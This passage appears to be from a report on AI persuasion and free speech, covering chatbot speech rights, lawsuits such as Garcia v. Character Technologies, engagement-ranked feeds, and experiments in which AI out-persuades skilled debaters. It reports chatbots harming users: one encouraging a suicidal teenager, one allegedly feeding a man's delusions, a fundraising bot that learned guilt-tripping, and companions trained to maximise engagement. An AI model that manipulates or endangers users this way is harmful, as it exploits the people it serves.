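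The worry does not depend on AI being unusually persuasive. McKenna doubts that it is or soon will be, but thinks that more messages can make up for each being less persuasive. In a simple model, people keep moving between a true view and a false one, and each side wins converts in proportion to the number of its messages people hear times the persuasiveness of each message. The shares settle when equal numbers move in each direction. If true messages are three times as persuasive and people hear both sides equally often, three-quarters of people end up with the true view. If they hear the false side six times as often, only a third do, even though each true message is still three times as persuasive.

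But people outside the companies that build the models use them too. McKenna compares persuasive AI to the Sophists of ancient Greece, who taught argument for money and would supply a case for any conclusion. A model will likewise argue against eating meat for one user and in favour of it for the next. If both sides of a dispute can use the same model, its makers do not control the result merely by having built it. To control it, they would have to refuse some customers or slant the arguments, or some customers would have to be able to spread far more arguments than others.

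More hopefully, cheaper persuasion may help people who could never afford the expensive kind. In *First Amendment Governance*, the legal scholar Yasmin Dawood (2025) acknowledges that social media has made communication more equal by reducing the cost of speech, though she thinks the platforms' wealth and power can distort democratic debate. Social media made it cheaper to publish a message, and language models now make it cheaper to write one too. A group like Jacob Abrams and his associates could now translate a leaflet into dozens of languages and answer readers' questions all night.

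Whether cheaper persuasion narrows the gap between weak and powerful groups depends on how people respond to repetition. Suppose a tenants' group has £500 to oppose a developer who has £50,000, in a town of 10,000 households. When a tailored letter costs £5, the tenants can send 100 and the developer can write to every household. If the cost falls to 5p, the tenants can also write to every household, while the developer can send each one a hundred letters. If people only need to hear each side's case once, the tenants have gained far more than the developer. But if people are swayed by each side's share of the letters, the tenants are no better off, because they still send about 1% of the total.

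Meiklejohn's moderator would have solved this by stopping the developer from repeating the same argument a hundred times. Letters and private messages have no such moderator, and any moderator would have to decide which messages were repetitions. Getting people's attention also may not get easier as writing does. Once anyone can produce a competent argument, whoever controls what people see may gain more of the advantage.

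Even a balanced supply of arguments might leave citizens with little understanding. McKenna considers an argument based on Mill's remark that someone who knows only their own side of a case knows little even of that side. If people let AI summarise every body of evidence, there may eventually be questions on which nobody has examined the evidence or can give the reasons for the accepted answer. McKenna is undecided about this argument, because it is unclear why summaries would make everyone stop reading and arguing for themselves. The same tools could also give each voter the best case for the other side, which Mill thought most people never learned.

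Simpson worries more about the forms arguments take than about who controls them. He proposes replacing the metaphor of a marketplace of ideas with that of a connected city, where people can choose between trains, buses, bicycles and walking because each suits different journeys. People likewise need essays, phone calls, documentaries and long conversations, since some ideas come across well in one form and badly in another. He imagines a communication system that nearly everyone uses and nobody censors, but which puts all messages in much the same format. Simpson thinks it would make people worse at thinking for themselves, though someone who thinks only about the marketplace would find little wrong with it. He sees signs of such a future in the concentration of ownership and in software that standardises how people write. He admits that this is partly a hunch.

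Variety of this kind could also make optimised persuasion harder. Persuaders can easily test messages on a service that records every click, but it is much harder for them to test what neighbours say to each other at a bus stop. A voter who hears about the tram in several settings has more chances to notice that the messages on her phone leave something out. That protection weakens if the neighbours all got their arguments from the same source.

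A government that tried to restore balance would first need to know what a fair sample of arguments looks like, and people on opposite sides will disagree about that. The government may also be a persuader. McKenna describes public health officials who use AI chatbots to persuade people to accept a new vaccine, because more than 95% of the population needs to take it. People who trust the vaccine may welcome this as public information, while those who doubt it may see a powerful speaker making other views hard to hear. If the same government also decided how much persuasion other people's chatbots could do, it would be limiting its own critics.

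## Whether machine-written persuasion is anyone's protected speech

A government that limits what chatbots may argue can reply that it has silenced nobody. Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025) quotes Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's deputy prime minister, as saying, "Freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence." If a machine has no speech rights, the argument goes, a law against its persuasion violates none, and the state may regulate that persuasion as freely as it regulates household appliances.

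That conclusion follows only if nobody else has a right at stake. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026), considers whether the AI system, the company that develops it or the people who use it have such a right. Users may have rights as speakers, when they publish what a model has written, and as listeners.

### The machine and its makers

One argument against giving the system rights is that rights protect interests, and the system has none. John Basl and Joseph Bowen argue that an AI could hold rights only if things could go well or badly for it. They say this would require consciousness, which AI lacks. Eric Schwitzgebel replies that nobody knows whether AI systems are conscious, or is likely to find out soon. Some people might therefore grant them rights as a precaution. But an interest in not suffering is different from an interest in speaking,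 so a ban on sales talk would harm a conscious sales chatbot only if it cared about giving the talk.

A second argument is that machines, unlike people, cannot endorse what they say. The legal scholar Tim Wu argued in 2013 that speaking machines are tools for other people's communication, because they cannot identify with the information they handle. Another legal writer, Garvey, objected that people often speak from unconscious emotion, without endorsing their words on reflection. Brown answers that people can still consider their words and take them back, even if they often don't, and he doubts that AI systems can do this. A model that argues for the tram in one conversation and against it in the next seems to endorse neither position. Barristers also argue either side, but they have convictions of their own. The argument depends on what AI systems can do, so it could weaken as they improve.

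Developers have a better claim to free speech protection. *Chatbot Output Can Reflect Human Expression* (2025), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, describes how a company's views can shape a chatbot's answers. During training, a company can tell its human raters to reward answers that agree with the scientific consensus on climate change, or answers that deny it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated social media companies' moderation rules as expressive choices, and a developer can argue that it makes similar choices when training a model.

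The comparison with an editor fits the views a company deliberately builds into a model better than it fits words that optimisation happens to produce. One example is the charity whose chatbot learned to hint that donors had let it down. The charity chose its cause, and a ban on using chatbots to raise money for that cause would interfere with its message. But nobody at the charity chose the guilt trip, so a rule against it would leave the charity free to say everything it had meant to say. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners "hand the reins" to an AI tool and tell it to remove hateful content. An editor may give a columnist just as much freedom, but the columnist is a person with speech rights.

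American law also treats conduct as expression only if someone intends it to convey a message and the audience is likely to recognise that message. Brown doubts that users would see a message in a safeguard that stops a conversation from becoming too sexual. He also notes that American corporations often invoke the First Amendment for purposes that have little to do with expression, such as selling patients' prescription records.

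### The person who sends it

In a 2025 article that Brown discusses, the philosopher Sarah Fisher argues that people who ask a model for a text such as a leaflet have too little control over the output to be its sole authors, because the model determines many of the details of wording and form. She concludes that the output lacks the expressive value of human writing, does not qualify for the same protection and should carry a label. But if a user adopts the text as their own, for instance by pasting it into a social media post, she counts it as the user's speech.

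Brown objects that the exception may undermine her case for labels. If pasting a paragraph into a post is enough to adopt it, posting a fake video of a politician should be enough to adopt the video, and very little of what people publish would still need a label.

People often speak in words they did not write. A president reads a speechwriter's draft aloud, and thousands of people sign a petition that one of them wrote. We treat the words as theirs because they have seen them and are willing to answer for them. By that standard, a modern Jacob Abrams who used a model to write his leaflet, read it and threw it from a window would have as good a claim to protection as Abrams himself did.

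It is harder for someone to adopt a model's words as her own when the model talks to people directly. An organiser who uses a chatbot to hold ten thousand private conversations with voters cannot read each reply before it goes out, because the model writes it in response to what the voter has just said. She can endorse the campaign's aim and her instructions to the model, but she can hardly adopt sentences she has never seen. Her claim to be the speaker is therefore much stronger for the leaflet than for the conversations.

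### The person who hears it

Even if all these claims failed, listeners would still have a claim of their own. Brown summarises the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that the government must justify a restriction to the people who want to hear the speech, even when the speaker has no constitutional rights. Sunstein relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), which arose when the United States refused a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist invited to an academic colloquium. The Supreme Court accepted that the refusal affected the First Amendment rights of Americans who wanted to hear him, but upheld the refusal. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, published by the Washington think tank AEI, also cites *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, in which the Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad.

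Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson apply this reasoning to chatbots. They imagine a law restricting AI output that criticises the government or discusses abortion or climate change. Such a law would make it harder for users to hear arguments that might affect their political and moral decisions. If only machines' rights mattered, the government would not have to justify the law to anyone, which is a strong reason to reject the argument that AI output is unprotected because machines have no rights.

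A right to information can also support regulation. Brown's *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (Blog of the APA, 2026) describes a hypothetical ban on selling chatbots unless their developers can show that the chatbots give diverse views on controversial issues. If the right means that the state must leave sources of information alone, the ban violates it. But Rubén Marciel bases the right on each citizen's interest in being well informed and in having well-informed fellow citizens, and those interests might require the state to intervene. People who distrust censors have reason to prefer the first reading.

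How much protection a chatbot's words receive depends on the theory of free speech. Suppose the campaign against the tram sends Maria a chatbot that argues with her for twenty minutes, using whatever has worked best on similar voters. On Shiffrin's thinker-based view, speech is valuable because it lets people develop their minds and make them known to one another. This view seems to give the chatbot's words little protection, because the chatbot probably has no mind to make known and its sentences need not match what anyone in the campaign believes. It fully protects Maria's replies, because they are the sincere speech of a thinker.

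On Scanlon's 1972 view, Maria is entitled to weigh the chatbot's reasons even though a machine wrote them. The argument from distrust of censors would also justify protecting much of the chatbot's output.

Shiffrin's theory partly overlaps with the listener-based theories. Brown notes that arguments for users' right to information fit well with Shiffrin's thinker-based view, because chatbots might help people develop some of the capacities they need to think for themselves. If Maria had opened a chatbot herself to work out what she thought about the tram, Shiffrin's theory would give some reason to protect its answers, but it gives much less reason to protect a chatbot that somebody else sent to change her vote.

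### When the listener is the target

An interest in receiving information may not include an interest in being manipulated. Maria has reason to want facts about the tram, and perhaps reason to want the best case against it. But a campaign does not seem to serve any interest of hers by choosing the moment when she is too tired to question its message, or by hiding evidence that would change her mind. Marciel's two interests don't support the campaign's case, since the hidden evidence would have left both Maria and her fellow voters better informed. A defence of speech based on its benefits to listeners should not protect methods that remove those benefits.

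But people can want to hear things that are bad for their judgement. Some users enjoy a companion that they know is flattering them, and Sunstein's principle requires the government to justify itself to them too. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, argues that adulthood presumes a capacity for judgement, "including the freedom to err".

An adult's wish to hear what an AI system says carries less weight when the system has helped to produce that wish. Someone who has spent months with a chatbot trained to keep them talking will probably say they want to continue, whether or not it is doing them good. Yet officials who could dismiss a wish for that reason could dismiss almost any wish to hear a persuasive speaker. Manipulation is easier to take into account when the listener complains of it, as when a user sues a company after finding out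 how its chatbot influenced them. The court can then protect the listener without overruling them, although a ruling against the company may still affect other users who want the chatbot left as it is.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and later suits

American courts have met these questions mainly in lawsuits over deaths and violence. In April 2023 Sewell Setzer III, aged fourteen, began using Character.AI, an app on which people talk to simulated characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, says he became addicted to it within months. He died by suicide in February 2024. Shortly before, he had told a chatbot imitating a *Game of Thrones* character that he could "come home right now", and it had encouraged him to do so. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the app's output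 was speech that its users had a right to receive.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let the case proceed in May 2025. In a footnote, she ruled out rights for the chatbot because it is not a "person", citing a 1983 decision about a talking cat. But she allowed the company to assert its users' rights as listeners, comparing it to a beer seller who had challenged an Oklahoma law on behalf of young men barred from buying weak beer. The seller and the young men both wanted the sale. A company accused of exploiting a user is less able to represent that user's interests, though it may adequately represent others who enjoy the app. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman wondered what First Amendment role the defendants had if they were neither the listeners nor,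 apparently, claiming to be the publishers.

The company still had to show that the output was speech. Conway wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". They had compared the chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media without saying which similarities mattered. The app's output seemed to her closer to Barrett's example of owners who hand control to an AI. But she said only that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", which left the company free to argue the point again with more evidence.

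No appeal court reviewed Conway's decision. The parties settled, and an order of 7 January 2026 confirmed the dismissal, according to Legal Newsline's *Orlando mom whose son took own life settles AI chatbot suit*. Some scholars expect other courts to disagree with her. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, argues that existing First Amendment doctrine protects AI-generated content despite its harms, and fears that this doctrine is becoming disconnected from the democratic purposes of free speech.

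Later cases have not settled the matter. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* cites a tracker that counts nearly a hundred liability suits against AI developers, but Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* found in July 2026 that courts had given no definitive guidance. In April 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco refused to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who killed his mother and then himself. The ruling was not based on free speech. It addressed whether the suit could run alongside a similar one in state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

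Developers can cite older cases about books and games. In one, two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to pick mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable for the book's mistakes. Another court rejected a mother's claim that *Dungeons & Dragons* had led to her son's suicide. FIRE fears that developers facing broad liability would stop their chatbots from discussing whole subjects, because nobody can check every answer in advance. That would be a real loss for listeners. But unlike the encyclopedia, which gave every reader the same text, a chatbot can adjust its next sentence in response to signs that a user is in distress.

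People suing AI companies often try to avoid the free speech question by challenging a product's design instead of its words. Conway noted that Garcia's complaints covered both what the characters said and how the company had built the app, including its failure to check users' ages. *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that a California judge drew a similar line in a social media case in June 2026 and upheld a verdict based on harmful design features. Training that makes a chatbot more persuasive is harder to separate from what it says than an age check is, because the training works by changing the words it produces.

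A court may have to confront that problem in the lawsuits that survivors and victims' families have brought against OpenAI over ChatGPT's part in a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. One victim's widow argues that the First Amendment cannot shield the company (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI also says that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If the judge accepts either point, the case could end without a ruling on whether ChatGPT's answers were speech.

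## What engagement-driven feeds do to beliefs and behaviour

People write nearly everything in a social media feed, so it is easier to say whose speech it is than with a chatbot's output. The feed influences people through the order in which it shows posts, which is designed to hold their attention rather than to change their minds.

### How a feed ranks posts

When Maria opens a social media app, the software collects candidate posts from accounts she follows and often from strangers. It then estimates how likely she is to react to each one, based on what she and similar people have done before. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's software was predicting ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.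 For each post, software of this kind multiplies each predicted probability by a weight set by the company and adds up the results. It then puts the posts with the highest totals at the top.

Suppose two posts about the tram compete for first place in Maria's feed. One accurately summarises the auditor's report on the tram's cost, and the other says the council is laughing at the people who will pay for it. The scores might be as follows, using invented weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a share and 20 for a reply.

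| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a share | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's report | 12% | 2% | 1% | 0.52 |
| Angry post | 6% | 1% | 8% | 1.76 |

The angry post scores much higher, although Maria is twice as likely to like or share the auditor's report. Accuracy is not part of the formula. If the company cut the weight on replies from 20 to 1, the auditor's report would score higher, by 0.33 to 0.24. A reply that corrects the angry post also raises its score as much as one that agrees with it, so neighbours who correct it may be pushing it up other people's feeds.

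Whatever Maria does next becomes data for later predictions. Writers also learn from the results. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* describes a loop in which people who want attention repeat whatever ranks well, and the ranking then adapts to what they do.

People's own choices also shape what they see. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which people often reached extreme YouTube videos through links on other sites or channels they had subscribed to. Before these studies, many commentators thought that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to such videos step by step. Researchers therefore need a baseline for ranked feeds, and they often use a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a person follows.

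### Switching the ranking off, and on

During the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on a set of experiments published in 2023. In one, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved consenting users of both services to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the services and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less abusive language. Milli and colleagues report that the change had no significant effect on affective polarisation (hostility towards supporters of the other party). In another experiment, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed Facebook users fewer posts from like-minded sources. That did not measurably change attitudes either, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026).

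These null results are good evidence that a few months with a different feed did not transform Americans' politics. They are weaker evidence of what years of ranking had already done. Participants had used the usual feed before the experiment began, so it could already have changed their views. Everyone else stayed on that feed during the experiment, and people kept writing posts for the audience its ranking would select.

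*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested that last possibility by switching the ranking on for some users and off for others. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active American users (4,965, according to Nature Asia) to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more and became more conservative on some current issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Moving people from the algorithmic to the chronological feed produced no comparable change.

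The algorithmic feed showed more posts by conservative activists and fewer by traditional news outlets. Gauthier and colleagues found that users began to follow some of those activists and kept following them after the algorithm was turned off, so their chronological feeds still included the activists' posts. This helps to explain why turning the algorithm off did not undo the effect of turning it on, and it is a reason to interpret the null results from Facebook cautiously.

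Even on X, the experiment found no effect on which party people said they supported or on affective polarisation. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than deeper political identities. The study covers one service in one year, and people who choose a chronological feed may be unusual. It also does not establish whether the conservative tilt came from predicting engagement or from some other decision by the company. That distinction matters a good deal for the free speech argument, because an owner who tilts a feed on purpose is much closer to an ordinary persuader than one whose feed tilts as a side effect of predicting engagement.

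### What people click on and what they say they want

It would be odd to complain that a ranked feed exploits people if it gives them what they want. Milli and colleagues studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 to test whether ranking does this. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

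Twitter's engagement ranking chose tweets that expressed more anger than the newest tweets did, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of the ordinary variation between tweets), and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. Readers felt somewhat worse about that side afterwards, by 0.17. Overall they liked the ranked tweets very slightly more than the newest ones (by 0.06), but they liked the ranked political tweets less (by 0.18). Twitter's internal tests had shown that the same ranking made people spend more time on the service, so they were using it more without especially wanting the political posts it chose.

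A feed built from what people say they want can show them less from their opponents. Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by stated preference and found less anger. But this feed reduced hostility mainly by dropping tweets from the reader's opponents, while tweets attacking those opponents stayed about as common as before. Mill would have objected to readers hearing less from the other side. The pool of tweets was small, though, and half of it came from the engagement ranking, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to choose from.

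### Changing what people see on purpose

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) re-ranked X feeds without the company's help. In the summer of 2024, they asked American users to install a browser extension that rearranged posts as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged posts containing at least four. The extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed in one experiment and inserted extra ones in a parallel experiment. Each experiment had its own control group, and 1,256 people finished.

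After a week, people who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party's supporters than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Both results were only just statistically significant, and the first could plausibly be anything from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The researchers compare these shifts to roughly three years of change in how American partisans feel about each other. That is a large change for one week, but nobody knows how long it lasts. Changes in anger and sadness appeared while people were scrolling but were no longer statistically significant in the survey afterwards.

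About three-quarters of the participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X. So a change in ranking can alter how people feel about their opponents without most of them noticing. This is closer to manipulation, as the hidden-influence account defines it, than to an argument someone could answer.

The experiment also complicates the story of the angry tram post. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but the flagged ones attracted no more than moderate political posts. Removing most of the flagged posts did not measurably reduce likes, reposts or time on X, so a company might be able to show people less hostility without losing much engagement. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) went further and compared five alternative rankings, four of which aimed to reduce polarisation, among 9,386 adult social media users whom survey companies recruited between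 July and October 2024.

Together, these studies show that ranking changes what people see and how they feel while looking at it. Its effects on wider attitudes have ranged from undetectable on Facebook and Instagram to a few points on X.

### Facebook and the violence in Myanmar

None of these experiments measured violence, and someone who feels two degrees colder towards a person is still far from attacking them. Myanmar is the best-known case in which people blame a feed for mass violence. In August 2017 the army began an operation in Rakhine State that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh, and thousands of people died.

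Some of Facebook's role in this is well established. Many people in Myanmar used the internet almost entirely through Facebook. Military personnel ran pages there under false or hidden identities, and hateful posts about the Rohingya circulated for years while the company employed very few reviewers who could read Burmese. A United Nations fact-finding mission called Facebook a useful instrument for people spreading hatred. In 2018 the company removed the army commander's page and admitted that it had not done enough to stop people using its service to incite violence offline.

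It is much less clear how much of the violence Facebook caused, and the UN mission itself asked for an independent investigation of that question. Soldiers acting under orders did not need Facebook to know whom to attack. Serious violence between Buddhists and Rohingya had broken out in 2012, when hardly anyone in Myanmar was online. Hateful posts may have influenced civilians more, leading them to join in or look away, but that would be hard to measure.

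Isolating the effect of the ranking is harder still. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that Facebook's algorithms had amplified hatred of the Rohingya, which goes further than saying the company failed to remove it. To test this, researchers would need to know what people would have seen in an unranked feed and what they would then have done. Yanagizawa-Drott could make a comparison of this kind for Rwandan radio because hills blocked the signal in some places. Comparing places in Myanmar with and without phone coverage would not isolate the ranking, because coverage probably reached richer and better-connected places first and hateful messages also spread by private chat. The evidence supports blaming the company for ignoring warnings far better than it supports any estimate of how many deaths the ranking caused.

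### Whether ranking is expression

A government that wanted to regulate ranking in the United States would first have to deal with *Moody v. NetChoice*. Florida and Texas had restricted how large platforms could moderate posts, because legislators thought the companies discriminated against conservatives. In 2024 the Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts for more analysis, but the majority also reasoned that platforms combine many voices into "a distinctive expressive offering" when they curate their feeds, a phrase quoted in *Pluralism and Listeners’ Choices Online*. That reasoning covered feeds that apply a company's own content standards. As Brown notes, the Court declined to rule on whether a company also speaks through its recommendation algorithm.

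In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a choking challenge that TikTok had recommended to her. TikTok relied on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects internet companies from liability for content that other people post. Judge Patty Shwartz of the federal appeals court wrote that TikTok, by choosing what to promote to specific users, "is engaged in its own first-party speech". Section 230 did not protect that speech, so the court revived part of the lawsuit. A company that claims First Amendment protection for its ranking as expression may therefore lose its protection under Section 230.

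West, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, whom Brown quotes, deny that ranking is expression. They argue that moderators remove posts to convey the platform's values, whereas a recommendation system only predicts behaviour and shows whatever will maximise some measure of success. Brown replies that people can choose what to predict for expressive reasons. For example, a chief executive might promote posts that please people who usually disagree with each other, because she thinks a less divided country would be better. He thinks even a purely engagement-based ranking could be expressive, and compares it to a local editor's instruction to print whatever readers enjoy because they deserve a good time after work.

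Brown seems right that predicting and expressing are compatible, and his examples show that the choice of target can be expressive. But that doesn't make every resulting order of posts a message from the company. Unlike the editor, who presumably reads the articles, nobody at the platform has read the two tram posts or thinks that the angry one deserves to come first. Brown leaves the matter open and suggests that any speech right the company has might not settle whether the government may regulate it. If ranking defeats the purposes for which people value free speech, the state has a reason to act, although the risk of abuse by officials might outweigh it.

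The comment *Pluralism and Listeners’ Choices Online* describes the legal scholar James Grimmelmann's view that the point of a free speech system is to match speakers with people who want to hear them. He would let the government step in when a service shows people results that differ from its own judgement of what they would find relevant. That rule might cover a company that knew its users valued the political posts at the top of their feeds less than the ones further down. The comment illustrates a difficulty with an imaginary service, Balanced Social Media, which openly shows its users some views they would prefer to avoid. A law that always favoured listeners' wishes might forbid this service, though the people most in need of an opposing view would be the least likely to ask for one.

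### The addictive design trials of 2026

American juries have begun to hear claims about feeds that do not depend on what anyone came to believe. The first plaintiff to reach trial in Los Angeles was a twenty-year-old woman called Kaley, who said that compulsive use of YouTube and Instagram from childhood had contributed to her depression and other problems. Her lawyers blamed features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. Because of Section 230, jurors had to ignore the content of the posts and videos she saw, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. They had to find that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming her, but not that it was the only cause.

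In March 2026 a majority of the jurors found both companies negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. They assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. The trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, and both companies appealed in July. Reports from early November mention no decision on the appeals.

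Later test cases have ended before a jury could decide them. Meta settled with two more teenagers just before their trial, and Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026). In August, Meta had settled with nearly every US state and territory for up to $18 billion and agreed to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers, The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports. In the companies' favour, a California appeals court declined to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims, as Curley (2026) reports in *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. New Mexico's $25 billion judgment against Meta, from October, instead concerned statements about users' data and the company's moderation of posts that the court found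 deceptive.

Meta argues that Kaley was addicted to what other people had posted and not to the platform, so Section 230 should protect the company (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) objects that the plaintiffs' lawyers have relabelled editorial decisions as product defects. This has some merit, because endless scroll would not hook anyone without content.

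But the features differ in how closely they are tied to content. If the company had turned off autoplay, Kaley could still have watched every video by pressing a button. Changing what the ranking optimised for would have changed which videos she was offered. The case for treating autoplay as a design feature is strong, and the case for ranking is weaker, so a verdict that covers both does not establish which features a court should treat as design.

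A new California law, AB 1709, may force judges to decide whether personalised feeds are protected expression. The law, which the governor signed in September 2026, restricts features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay for users under sixteen. Meta, Google and TikTok have sued to block it, relying largely on *Moody*, and Meta says that designing a personalised feed is a protected editorial decision, according to Katzenberger and Mak in *Meta, TikTok, Google sue to block California teen social media law*.

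### Influence without a persuader

Maria and the neighbour who wrote the angry post are the listener and speaker of Scanlon's 1972 argument, and neither has done anything unusual. The neighbour may have been sincere, and Maria can judge the post for herself. She is much less able to judge why she has seen six posts like it and nothing from the auditor. Her problem resembles that of the man who saw only the heads, except that nobody selected the posts to convince her of anything. The software would have shown her the auditor's report just as readily if the report had attracted more replies.

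Protecting every post therefore does not guarantee Maria a fair sample of the arguments. Punishing the neighbour would be the wrong remedy, because he did not choose how many people would see his post or what would appear beside it. A rule about ranking could leave his post on the service for anyone who looked for it. That would take less away from listeners than the censorship Scanlon had in mind, though the effect may be the same for an author whose post nobody sees.

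In the X experiment, moving to the algorithmic feed led only five or six more people in every hundred to consider the Trump investigations unacceptable. That is enough to affect a close election if it carries over to votes, which the experiment did not show. It is not evidence that users had lost the ability to judge what they read. A legislature that set the feed's weights itself would gain similar influence over which side of the tram dispute people saw first, and legislators, unlike the software, would have their own views on the dispute.

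## How AI persuaders compare with people in experiments

An AI persuader's influence is easier to study than a feed's because researchers can give AI and human persuaders the same position to argue and the same kind of listener, then compare their influence fairly directly.

### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 listeners. The researchers preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting any data. In the first three, each listener rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a partner for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Software matched listeners at random with an AI model, a human persuader, or a chatbot that talked about something non-political.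 The researchers did not tell listeners whether their partner was human.

The researchers recruited four groups of human opponents, three of them chosen for skill or experience. The first group was ordinary online workers. For the second, the researchers ran a tournament among 1,154 others and invited the best 87 to compete. The third was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the policy positions themselves, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The last was 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

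| Human persuaders | How far they moved listeners (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI models moved listeners by about 13 points on average. A listener who moved from 20 to 33 would still be opposed, so this average doesn't show how many people changed sides. Among listeners who began by opposing the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. In the first two experiments, the highest estimate for any individual human persuader was 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI models.

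Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place. After eight hours of coaching, they moved listeners by 9.7 points. The improvement was small enough to be due to chance, and the AI still moved listeners 4.1 points more than they did.

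The format favoured the AI models in some ways, because the human persuaders had to type, could not paste in prepared answers and were talking to strangers. A good salesperson might have done better, and so might a friend or doctor whom the listener already trusted. The results show that current models beat skilled people at arguing by text, but they don't show how the models would do against the same people face to face.

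### Thirty-seven claims against twelve

The AI models' replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. To find out how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI models write replies of about 55 words and wait 92 seconds before each one. These models did no better than the coached debaters. The estimated difference was zero, though the true difference could plausibly be up to 1.7 points in either direction.

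Slowing the models down also cut the number of checkable factual claims they made in a conversation, from about 37 to about 12. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much listeners changed their views. Human persuaders who made more claims were also more persuasive. Most conversations with human persuaders relied mainly on stories, shared values or sympathetic questions, and these were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts.

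Slowing the models also gave listeners less to read and more time to think of objections, so the result cannot prove that the claims were what persuaded people. However, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the word count did. Listeners also rated the slowed models about 12 points lower on the strength of their arguments and on how much they taught, but only about 7 points lower on making listeners feel understood.

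Hackenburg and colleagues offer three reasons why more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little weight to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Or listeners may treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The data do not show which explanation is right, but the answer matters for any defence of free speech based on the listener's judgement. If Maria finds one good reason among 37 claims, she has used her judgement in the ordinary way. If she is impressed because there are 37, the chatbot could have had the same effect with weaker claims. Whether giving her so many claims counts as manipulation depends partly on why they persuade her.

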